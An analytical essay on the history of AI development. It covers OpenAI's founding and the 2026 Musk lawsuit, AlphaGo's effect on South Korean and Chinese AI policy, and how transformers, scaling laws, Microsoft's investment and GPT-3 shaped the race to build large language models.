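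The mission did persuade people to accept less money. According to Brockman's February e-mail, Ian Goodfellow was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year as a researcher at Google. OpenAI's standard offer was $175,000 plus a yearly performance bonus of $125,000, which could fall to nothing or rise well above that, although Brockman was willing to give Goodfellow the founding team's terms. Goodfellow joined in March 2016 and was back at Google about a year later. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founders about $1.25 million a year, according to the same e-mail. Facebook didn't need to promise AGI to make an offer like that, so part of the competition for researchers would have happened without OpenAI or its mission.

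### What they said later

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the founders had to explain under oath why they had started OpenAI.

Musk traced OpenAI to an argument with Page. He told the jury that Page had called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species (Fortune, 2026). Altman testified that one reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). Brockman said that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times". The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil.

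All three accounts fit the e-mails, but each also served the interests of the witness who gave it. Musk needed the jury to believe that he had given money to protect humanity, and by then he owned a competing AI company, xAI. Altman's principle was a reason to resist Google in 2015, and in 2026 it also helped him defend having resisted Musk, who had sought control of OpenAI in 2017. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was present at Musk's quarrel with Page, also described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. But the book came out two years after OpenAI's founding, while the fear of Google appears in documents from 2015.

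Some journalists' summaries claim more than the documents support. Fortune (2023) wrote that the founders "explicitly chose" a non-profit in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Altman did mention Google and a non-profit in the same e-mail in May 2015. But in one e-mail that November Musk was still proposing an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it, and in another he preferred an independent non-profit that might one day earn more than it spent. Google was a reason to start a laboratory, but it did not determine the legal form. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) is closer to the e-mails when it says that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI "in large part" to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis.

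The verdict doesn't help to choose between these accounts. On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

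On 3 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His reasons, reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), were that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". In another post, Altman said Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

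Yudkowsky had spent much of his career warning that AGI could kill everyone, so this was a barbed compliment. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling him. Yudkowsky regarded OpenAI's founding as a disaster. On a podcast that month, he said that after the founding he had cried alone late at night and thought that humanity would "not rise above". He had already accused Musk of using OpenAI to destroy an emerging spirit of cooperation among AI developers and start a contest over who got to build AGI.

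The claim about DeepMind is correct, since Yudkowsky introduced the founders to their first large investor. The claim about OpenAI is plausible, but his influence there was less direct. Yudkowsky said in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. His ideas had reached a much wider public through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Musk and Altman both recommended before founding OpenAI. The claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is impossible to check and hard to believe, given what Hinton and his students contributed to the technology and what Google spent on it.

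Altman also stood to gain from saying this, because the best-known critic of AI companies might be taken less seriously if he had helped to create them. But Altman's post is unusual testimony. Founders more often claim that their work was inevitable, whereas he admitted that a few people's ideas had made a difference.

People who worried about AI therefore contributed to the competition. They ran the conference where DeepMind found its first backer, invested in DeepMind, and founded OpenAI because they feared DeepMind. Each step made sense to someone who believed that AGI was coming in any case and that what mattered was who would control it. Altman made this argument in his first e-mail to Musk. If enough people act on such a belief, AGI may come sooner, as in Merton's example of two nations that arm because each believes war is inevitable.

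### If the laboratories had never existed

One essay, "The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline", imagines a world where nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind and OpenAI never exist. Researchers still build AlexNet, but companies take years longer to buy chips and rebuild data centres around it. Researchers use reinforcement learning to route traffic and sell advertising. The first large language models appear inside cloud-computing companies as a dull business service, and nobody calls them "general".

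In the essay, most people learn about these models around 2025, when the models take over much of the world's office work. Investment is low for years because nobody has promised investors AGI. Then companies notice that larger models work better, and by the start of 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on training. The late start lets them use 2027 chips instead of 2024 ones, so they roughly catch up with the real world. The ending is more dangerous because nobody has worried about safety in the meantime.

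The author wrote this to challenge the assumption that a world without the worriers would have had slower progress and more time to prepare. He says that "none of this is evidence" and that it is only a story, but readers can still examine the assumptions it depends on.

Better chips can account for only a small part of the catching up. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, the same budget buys 2^(3/2.5), or about 2.3, times as much after a three-year delay. In the essay, models the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost only several million dollars to train, and companies then start spending billions, roughly a thousand times as much. So nearly all the catching up comes from a sudden willingness to spend, and the essay doesn't really explain why cautious companies would become so bold so quickly.

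The author also invents an event, unrelated to DeepMind or OpenAI, that makes chips plentiful. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the essay, pressure from European regulators during the pandemic leads it to license its technology to several other firms. Without this licensing, a late rush to build data centres would probably run into a chip shortage, which would prolong the delay.

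The story also cannot isolate the effect of the AGI label, because it removes the label, the fear of AI and the laboratories all at once.

The opposing view is that the pioneers drew in rivals who would not otherwise have entered, and that the speed-up was lasting. Alexander Berger, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has attributed a version of this argument to the physicist Michael Nielsen, without endorsing it. In that version, one of the largest effects of the movement that worried about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI, and so accelerate AI as a whole.

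OpenAI's founding is the best evidence for this view. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and within two years of the sale he was funding a competitor because he feared what Google would do with DeepMind. Without DeepMind, he and Altman would have lacked their clearest reason to start a laboratory. But Altman's first e-mail was about Google, which would still have had Hinton and its own large AI group. The pressure grew after OpenAI launched. In 2016 Musk compared DeepMind to a Super Bowl team and OpenAI to a team in the "Puppy Bowl", a television show in which puppies play with toys, and told his colleagues to improve dramatically.

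How DeepMind responded to its new rival is less clear. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that making AI freely available, as OpenAI promised to do, would not cure the dangers and might increase them. His letter objects to OpenAI's methods but does not show that DeepMind worked any faster because of OpenAI. The opposing view also needs evidence that DeepMind sped up, since a newcomer trying to catch the leader speeds up the competition less if the leader does not respond.

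Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all hiring neural-network researchers by 2013, before OpenAI existed, and this is the main evidence against the view that DeepMind and OpenAI caused the competition. Nearly all of that hiring would have happened without either laboratory, and it involved far more money than OpenAI had. The two laboratories probably had little effect on the total invested up to 2015. They had more effect on the direction of the work, because they gave some of the best researchers in the field a reason to work on general systems instead of products.

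How many years that saved depends on whether ideas or computing power limited progress. Sutskever, who had left Google to help found OpenAI, wrote to Musk in February 2016 that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He said that such ideas come from top people, and that huge computer clusters helped but mattered less. If he was right, gathering such people around one goal may have saved a good deal of time.

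## 2016 and 2017: AlphaGo and the national AI programmes

After the Atari program, DeepMind built AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory and each other's stones. A player has about 250 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. Chess, with about 35 moves at each of 80 turns, has roughly 10^123. No computer can search more than a tiny fraction of the possible games in either, but a chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces. All stones in Go are alike, and nobody had found a rule for judging Go positions that worked as well.

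AlphaGo used neural networks instead of such a rule. DeepMind trained one network on the games of strong human players, and it gave each possible move *a* a probability P(*a*) that such a player would choose it. Another network, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a given position. As AlphaGo looked ahead, it followed at each step the move with the highest value of (in simplified form)

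Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) / (1 + N(*a*))

where Q(*a*) is the average result of the lines it had already explored after that move, N(*a*) is the number of times it had explored the move, and c is a constant. AlphaGo therefore began with moves that a good player would consider, and relied more on its own results as the search went on.

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. 김, 안 and 추 (2016), in *AlphaGo의 인공지능*, a report from a South Korean software policy institute, wrote that people had expected humans to stay ahead at Go for some time. They added that Fan had learned the game in China, so he was a stronger opponent than his European title suggested. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March and won four games to one.

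Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and China, Japan and South Korea all have professional players. Fans credit its players with "a Zen-like intellectual refinement and wisdom", according to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, quoted in Newsweek (2019). Lee Sedol was a national figure in South Korea, where the large newspaper JoongAng Ilbo had a lead Go correspondent. During the match, the correspondent said, "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol," according to South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*.

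### South Korea

The South Korean government responded on 14 March, the day before the last game of the match, when the trade ministry met experts from companies and universities to discuss AI. The ministry planned to raise its yearly research funding for fields such as robots, drones and self-driving cars from 13 billion to 20 billion won, according to ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*. On 17 March the government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on AI by 2020.

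The South Korean government also promised to support a new research institute owned by companies. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* reported that Samsung, LG, Hyundai Motor and three others planned to put in about 3 billion won each. The state would pay for the main research projects once the companies had set up the institute, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*.

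Most of the trillion won was not new money. The best estimate comes from *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on AI investment priorities by 이, a researcher at the government's institute for science planning. The 2016 budget, fixed before the match, already contained 135.2 billion won for AI research. Projecting this forward, he expected the government to spend 744.1 billion won from 2016 to 2020 without any new plan. That leaves about 260 billion won of new money over five years, or roughly $215 million, which is less than the at least $400 million Google had paid for DeepMind.

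His estimate assumes that the trillion covered the same fields as the old budget, which was based on a broad definition of AI. Brain science received 35% of the 2016 money, while machine learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, received 2%.

Even so, the increase was large compared with the trend. Projected spending grows by only 5.3% a year, and the extra money raises the five-year total by 34%. If the rise was permanent, spending was about 5.7 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, using the formula for timing effects, ln(1.34)/ln(1.053). But this assumes that South Korea would have kept to its slow trend without the match, and there is good reason to doubt that.

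*Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2016), which a Korean policy journal accepted on 7 March 2016, two days before the first game, describes what officials were already doing. It lists Exobrain, a ten-year project begun in 2013 to build software that could answer questions at the level of a doctor or lawyer. Exobrain had a budget of 107 billion won, three quarters of it from the state. DeepView, a project on understanding images and video, and a smaller project on machine learning had both begun in 2014. But the average AI project at the science ministry got less than 200 million won a year (about $170,000), which Kim thought was too little to achieve much.

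Kim wanted long-term flagship projects, a separate AI committee and a central office for AI under the president. He worked for the state laboratory that ran much of Exobrain, so he had an interest in larger budgets. He could also point to Japan, which had declared 2016 its first year of AI and was increasing government spending on AI research from about $75 million to $170 million a year. Japan had decided on this before AlphaGo played in Seoul, and its increase was proportionally much larger than South Korea's.

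Kim described South Korea as a nut in a nutcracker, caught between Japan's better technology and China's growing strength. A government with that fear would probably have followed Japan within a year or two anyway, in which case the match brought the increase forward by that much rather than by 5.7 years. The science ministry evidently had something ready, because a five-year programme takes more than two days to draft, and ETNews described the ministry as speeding up work on its plans for an "intelligence information society".

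The match also changed what people called their work. 이 writes that after the announcement, ministries and companies competed fiercely for the money, and some relabelled existing projects as AI. ETNews reported that in May the government added an "intelligence information" industry to its existing technology strategy. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, credit the match with making ordinary Koreans familiar with the terms "artificial intelligence" and "fourth industrial revolution". The latter had been the theme of that January's World Economic Forum in Davos. The demonstration therefore helped to spread labels other than AGI.

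The government's announced plans then grew faster than the programme itself. In August 2016 the government approved a 768 billion won AI project, which may overlap with the trillion. The companies' institute was due in the first half of the year but opened in October, according to a list of national AI measures by SPRi, the software policy institute. A long-term plan followed in December. In May 2018 the science ministry announced another 2.2 trillion won for AI by 2022, according to OpenGov Asia. The Government of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set aside 1.7 trillion won for the next year alone, but this covered data and networks as well as AI. Because the categories changed so often, the announcements do not show whether the government ever spent the extra 260 billion.

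In 2017 the economist Park Dae-keun told the South China Morning Post that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" and that officials had paid it little attention before the match. Exobrain shows that he was partly wrong about the officials, though the tiny grants support his claim. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing, said in the same article that there had been "little change", but government and business had at least begun to see AI's importance.

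Companies were setting up AI laboratories and partnerships by then. SPRi's *국내 지능정보산업 실태에 대한 연구* (2017), a survey of the Korean AI software industry, found that firms had tended to increase their AI research over the past year. The institute asked 108 small and medium-sized firms, and 35 answered. AI research was growing in many countries in 2016, and the survey had no comparison group, such as similar firms in a country without a famous match, so the survey can't show how much of the rise was due to AlphaGo.

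### China

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player and the world's number one, by three games to nil. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's business in China, calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. His claim that it set off the Chinese government's rush into AI is the best-known one about AlphaGo and governments. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Its goals were for China to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some fields by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

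The plan came out less than two months after Ke's defeat. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), which is based partly on Ding's own translations of Chinese documents, describes much of what came before the plan. The table combines his account with dates from Kim and SPRi.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 2015 | The head of the search company Baidu proposes a national AI project, "China Brain" |
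| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| April 2016 | Three ministries and agencies publish a plan for the robotics industry |
| May 2016 | Four agencies publish a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government names 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
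| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan |

Ke's defeat therefore cannot have started the programme. By then AI was already a megaproject, a status that brings substantial state funding. Newsweek writes that Ke lost "with most of China watching", but this is doubtful, because Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reports that the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage. Lee invests in Chinese AI companies and benefits if people believe the whole country has mobilised behind them.

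The claim is more convincing when applied to the match in Seoul, sixteen months before the plan. Two professors who advised the government on the plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Ding accepts that this match was a turning point in China's view of AI. The professors were much closer to the decision than Lee was, and other evidence supports them. In April 2016 military thinkers, including some from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" also had their biggest spike of the year right after the match. Ding misdates both matches in the passage where he mentions the searches, but the order of events is clear in the rest of his study.

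If officials reconsidered at once, it is odd that they left AI off the list of national priority megaprojects four months later and added it only the following February. Perhaps the list was too far advanced to change, or something later mattered more. In October 2016 the White House published the first of three reports on AI. Its publication coincided with a large spike in Baidu searches, and some analysts have noticed similarities between the reports and the Chinese plan. The armed forces had been increasing their investment in AI since 2014, when the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy. So even if rivalry with the United States moved Chinese officials, AlphaGo was only one reason for it, and what the American government wrote may have mattered more.

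Officials also competed with each other. The May 2016 plan had put four agencies in charge of the AI industry. The State Council's 2017 plan placed its implementation office in one of them, the science ministry, and did not mention the other three. Ding cites a researcher who suspected that the science ministry was asserting its claim to high technology. Agencies with this motive would have wanted a national plan even without AlphaGo's victories.

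Ding concludes that the plan formalised existing work and made clear that AI was now a national priority, and that the main motive was economic. I would add that formalising existing work can still matter, because local governments and companies in China watch national plans closely, and a plan can draw in money beyond the central government's own spending.

The plan set targets but no budgets. It called for the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan a year by 2020. One market research firm expected the industry to produce about 15 billion in 2017, up 50% from 10 billion in 2016. To meet the target from there, it would have had to more than double its output every year.

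More AI companies started in China between 2014 and 2016 than in all earlier years combined, and they attracted more investment. But most of that period came before the match in Seoul, and the totals, like the Korean survey, have no comparison group. They are therefore evidence of a boom, but they don't establish whether AlphaGo enlarged it.

### The Sputnik comparison

Sputnik did not create an American programme where there had been none, though the usual version of the story suggests it did. CNAS's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017) gives that version, in which the satellite drove the United States into "a frenzy of research and investment" that eventually put people on the Moon. If AlphaGo had the same effect on China as Sputnik has in this story, it created a Chinese programme from nothing.

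The White House had announced in July 1955, more than two years before Sputnik, that the United States would launch a satellite. The Navy was building a rocket for it, the Army had another that could be adapted, and the Air Force was working on long-range missiles and a spy satellite. The Army was able to put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, only because it already had the rocket.

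Sputnik had more effect on institutions and money. In 1958 the US government founded the agency now called DARPA, which later ran Strategic Computing, and NASA, which took over the laboratories and staff of an older aeronautics agency. Congress also passed a law funding science, mathematics and language teaching, though officials had been working on proposals for such aid before the launch. President Kennedy did not set the goal of a Moon landing until May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space.

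The Sputnik comparison therefore fits AlphaGo better than many who use it realise. In both cases governments already had programmes, and a public shock made it easier to enlarge them. But Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket that could carry a nuclear weapon to an American city, whereas AlphaGo came from a company that had published its methods and threatened nobody directly.

Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities to argue that international investors and Chinese officials had come to speak about AI in similar terms. Both groups could use the phrase "Sputnik moment" to raise money, as DARPA had used the Japanese threat.

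AlphaGo's effect on timing is clearest in South Korea, where the government announced its programme two days after the last game. The match probably also increased the programme's funding, but by no more than about a quarter of the headline sum, and some of that money would have come later anyway. In China, the match may have helped make AI a separate national priority sooner, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate how much sooner, or any effect on spending. Wording changed in both countries. South Korean researchers relabelled old projects, and in 2017 China's premier used the term "artificial intelligence" in his annual report to the legislature for the first time.

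The South Korean and Chinese governments were not mainly trying to build AGI. South Korea's largest field of AI application in 2016 was medicine, and China wanted productivity and growth. AlphaGo probably sped up a contest for industrial leadership in AI. That contest gave later developers of general systems more trained researchers and more willing sponsors.

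## 2018 to 2022: large language models before ChatGPT

While governments were writing AI plans after AlphaGo's victories, a group of researchers, most of them at Google, were trying to improve machine translation and reduce the computing it required. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and nearly all its rivals. Their program set a record for English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips, a small fraction of the computing used to train the best earlier programs.

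Many earlier translation programs read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before it. A transformer handles all the words at once. For every word, or piece of a word, it computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To decide how much word *i* should draw on word *j*, it calculates

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key lists. It turns the scores for word *i* into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In "the bank raised its rates", the program can learn to draw heavily on "rates" when it represents "bank", which separates the lender from the riverside. No score depends on any other, so chips can calculate them all at the same time, and developers can train a larger model by adding chips.

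The original transformer had an encoder, which read the sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. Developers later found that they could build useful models from one half alone. According to *Transformer models* (2023), BERT and GPT, the two best-known families of the next few years, were both built this way.

### Pre-training and scaling laws

OpenAI released the first GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer, in June 2018. In generative pre-training, developers train a program to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text itself contains the right answers. The developers then train the program briefly on a specific task, such as answering questions. Google followed in October 2018 with BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, and was using it in its search engine a year later.

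In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as developers add text, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. They measured error by the loss. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and they averaged this over a large sample of text. As long as the model was big enough and had enough text, the average loss L fell with training compute C roughly as

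L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. A company could now train several small models, draw a line through their losses, and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger before paying for it. The formula doesn't predict which tasks the larger model will be able to do, so the investment was still a gamble, but the company had some idea of the odds.

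DeepMind's researchers published a more detailed version in March 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or 2.00. Having too little text added about four times as much to GPT-3's loss as having too few parameters. By the same formula, a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 using 1.2 trillion tokens and a third of the compute. Before this result, developers often competed on the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to who was ahead.

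The transformer came from ordinary product research at Google, which wanted to improve its translation service. Pre-training had several origins, and academics had shown in early 2018 that it worked with older kinds of neural network. The scaling laws owe more to the pursuit of AGI, because a company that wants the most general system possible has more reason than a search company to study what happens when a model is made a hundred times larger. But researchers at Baidu had reported similar regularities in December 2017, for translation and speech recognition among other tasks. Other companies were therefore able to find them too, but OpenAI was unusual in being willing to bet tens of millions of dollars on them.

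### Microsoft's billion

OpenAI needed a rich partner to make that bet. On 22 July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) gave the purpose as "building artificial general intelligence (AGI) with widely distributed economic benefits". The two companies would develop a platform within Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, that would "scale to AGI". In a joint press release that Microsoft (2019) published the same day, they also named AGI as the promise of the partnership. One of the largest companies was now using the term to explain a billion-dollar investment, whereas in 2010 there had been no sign that it affected any large company's spending.

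Microsoft may have invested for reasons other than AGI. Bass (2019), in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*, reported that the company was gaining a prominent customer for its cloud business. OpenAI would train its models on Azure and use no other cloud provider, so some of the $1 billion would return to Microsoft as revenue.

Microsoft was also afraid of Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, e-mailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind in training large models. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT because its computers were inadequate. Scott admitted that he had been dismissive of the AI laboratories while they were competing to play games, and began to take them seriously when they applied the same computing infrastructure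 to language. The e-mail became public in 2024 through the American government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote it for his superiors a month before the deal, so it is better evidence of Microsoft's motives than the press release.

Microsoft therefore invested mainly to compete with Google over large models and the products that depended on them. Scott's e-mail is also evidence that AlphaGo did little to hurry Microsoft. Microsoft would probably have spent heavily on language models within a few years anyway, but OpenAI's mission affected who got the money and what they did with it. Microsoft could profit from the deal without deciding whether it believed in AGI. Chris Nicholson, co-founder of the AI company Pathmind, told Fortune that AGI was "a kind of religious argument" in Silicon Valley, where people either believed in it or didn't.

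### How many projects were aiming at AGI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, twice tried to count the projects working on AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

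The 2020 survey used better methods and found many projects that Baum had missed in 2017, so the 60% increase is not a growth rate. Fitzgerald and colleagues regard even 72 as a lower bound. The counts also don't directly measure how far the AGI label had spread, because both surveys define AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and a project can aim at that without using the term. For example, the 2020 list includes ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that psychologists had been developing since before Goertzel and Legg took up the term. Finally, a project with a billion dollars counts the same as a small university group.

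The surveys show that dozens of groups were working on general AI before GPT-3 appeared. Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on what projects had published about themselves, and found that most corporate projects did not list profit as a goal, although many presumably sought it. So companies' statements about their goals, including AGI, did not fully reveal what they wanted.

### GPT-3 as a demonstration to specialists

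OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor. Earlier models usually needed extra training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often do a task after a user typed in a few examples.

The fullest account of GPT-3's cost and influence is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study Ben Cottier carried out during a fellowship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million in computing and that the whole project, including trial runs, cost about $49 million, though the total could have been anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. At $49 million, GPT-3 would have used up more than a third of all the donations OpenAI's non-profit ever received. OpenAI could hardly have afforded it without Microsoft or a similar backer.

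OpenAI released GPT-3 with little publicity. Its researchers tried to avoid hype in the paper and did not publish the blog post that normally accompanied a big result. For six weeks, Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1% or 2% of the level they reached in late July. Interest grew only after developers with early access began to post examples on Twitter. Toby Shevlane, a researcher who studied the release, found almost no tweets about GPT-3 on 12 July and about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working software.

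As a share of all Google searches, interest was highest in China, followed by South Korea at about a third of the Chinese level. The United States ranked 17th. The Chinese figure is hard to interpret because China blocks Google, and people who get around the block are more likely than most to work in technology. GPT-3's audience was mostly programmers and researchers. Most people could not try it, and it made far less impression on the general public than AlphaGo had in South Korea.

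### The models that followed

Specialists were the people who could build something similar, and many did. The table lists the main models comparable to GPT-3 in size. It draws on Cottier, Ding and Xiao's *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), and Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
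| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 207 billion | April 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | October 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, United States | 530 billion | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind, Britain | 280 billion | December 2021 |
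| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab, China | 260 billion | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google, United States | 540 billion | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta, United States | 175 billion | May 2022 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and partners, China | 130 billion | August 2022 |

Only some of these teams gave GPT-3 as their reason. Meta, formerly Facebook, built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research group, began with the same aim but reached only 20 billion parameters, largely because it couldn't get enough chips. DeepMind's researchers wrote that GPT-3 had inspired Gopher. Inspur's team compared Yuan 1.0's training compute with GPT-3's, but that doesn't show why they started the project. Microsoft had held the record for model size before GPT-3, so Megatron-Turing may have continued work already under way.

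National pride was another motive. When Naver announced HyperCLOVA, Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter that nations were "asserting their own AI capacity" by training models like GPT-3, according to VentureBeat. Ding and Xiao studied 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and found a good deal of nationalist comment about them in Chinese media. OpenAI did not offer access to GPT-3 in China, which made people there anxious that the country was being shut out.

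The Chinese models matched GPT-3 less closely than their size suggests. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and used less than a fifth as much compute. Ding and Xiao count Yuan 1.0 among the larger Chinese models that appeared within a year of GPT-3, but their table shows that it appeared 17 months after GPT-3.

China also had an institute openly pursuing AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which China's science ministry and the city of Beijing sponsor. Ding and Xiao describe it as apparently the country's most ambitious project with that aim. It opened in November 2018, before GPT-3, so GPT-3 cannot have prompted its founding, though it may have influenced what the academy built. In 2021 the academy announced WuDao 2.0, a series of models that foreign reporters described as a single model ten times the size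 of GPT-3. No paper clearly described the largest model in the series.

### How much GPT-3 sped up its rivals

Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models in detail. He defined a "GPT-3-like model" as one that learns to predict text, uses all its parameters for every prediction, and takes at least 10^23 operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine met this definition. He spent roughly 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He did most of the research from April to August 2022, so hindsight about ChatGPT can't have affected it much.

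The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, which DeepMind finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. The first successful explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. By then, better chips had reduced the cost of the final training run to about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI had paid.

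These lags don't show what would have happened without GPT-3. To estimate that, Cottier first asked when people in the field would have expected a model of this size. If he extended the earlier trend in training compute, GPT-3 was 25 months early. The largest models often sat well above the trend, and when he allowed for this it was only 2 months early. One researcher guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year sooner. Cottier gave these answers weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

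0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

He then lowered the figure, because the leading laboratories had been interested in such models since 2018. His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

The wide range is justified because the two estimates from the trend differ by almost two years, and the one with the most weight comes from looking at a graph. Former insiders also disagreed. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that his new colleagues had begun to scale up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise.

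Irving's move also makes it hard to tell what DeepMind was responding to. Cottier thinks OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published anything about the model. He could not tell whether DeepMind responded to what its staff knew privately, to the paper, or to the excitement in July. Only the paper and the July examples count as a public demonstration, so the effect of the demonstration alone may have been less than six months.

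The study bears on the dispute over whether ideas or computing power limit progress. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and text, but according to Cottier they had not realized that larger language models would be so useful and improve so predictably. For almost everyone else, the main obstacle was the cost of computing. GPT-3 could therefore immediately speed up work at the two richest laboratories, while smaller groups that learned the same lesson still had to find the money. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that made GPT-3-like models easier or more likely to develop, ahead of free computing from sponsors and free software for training.

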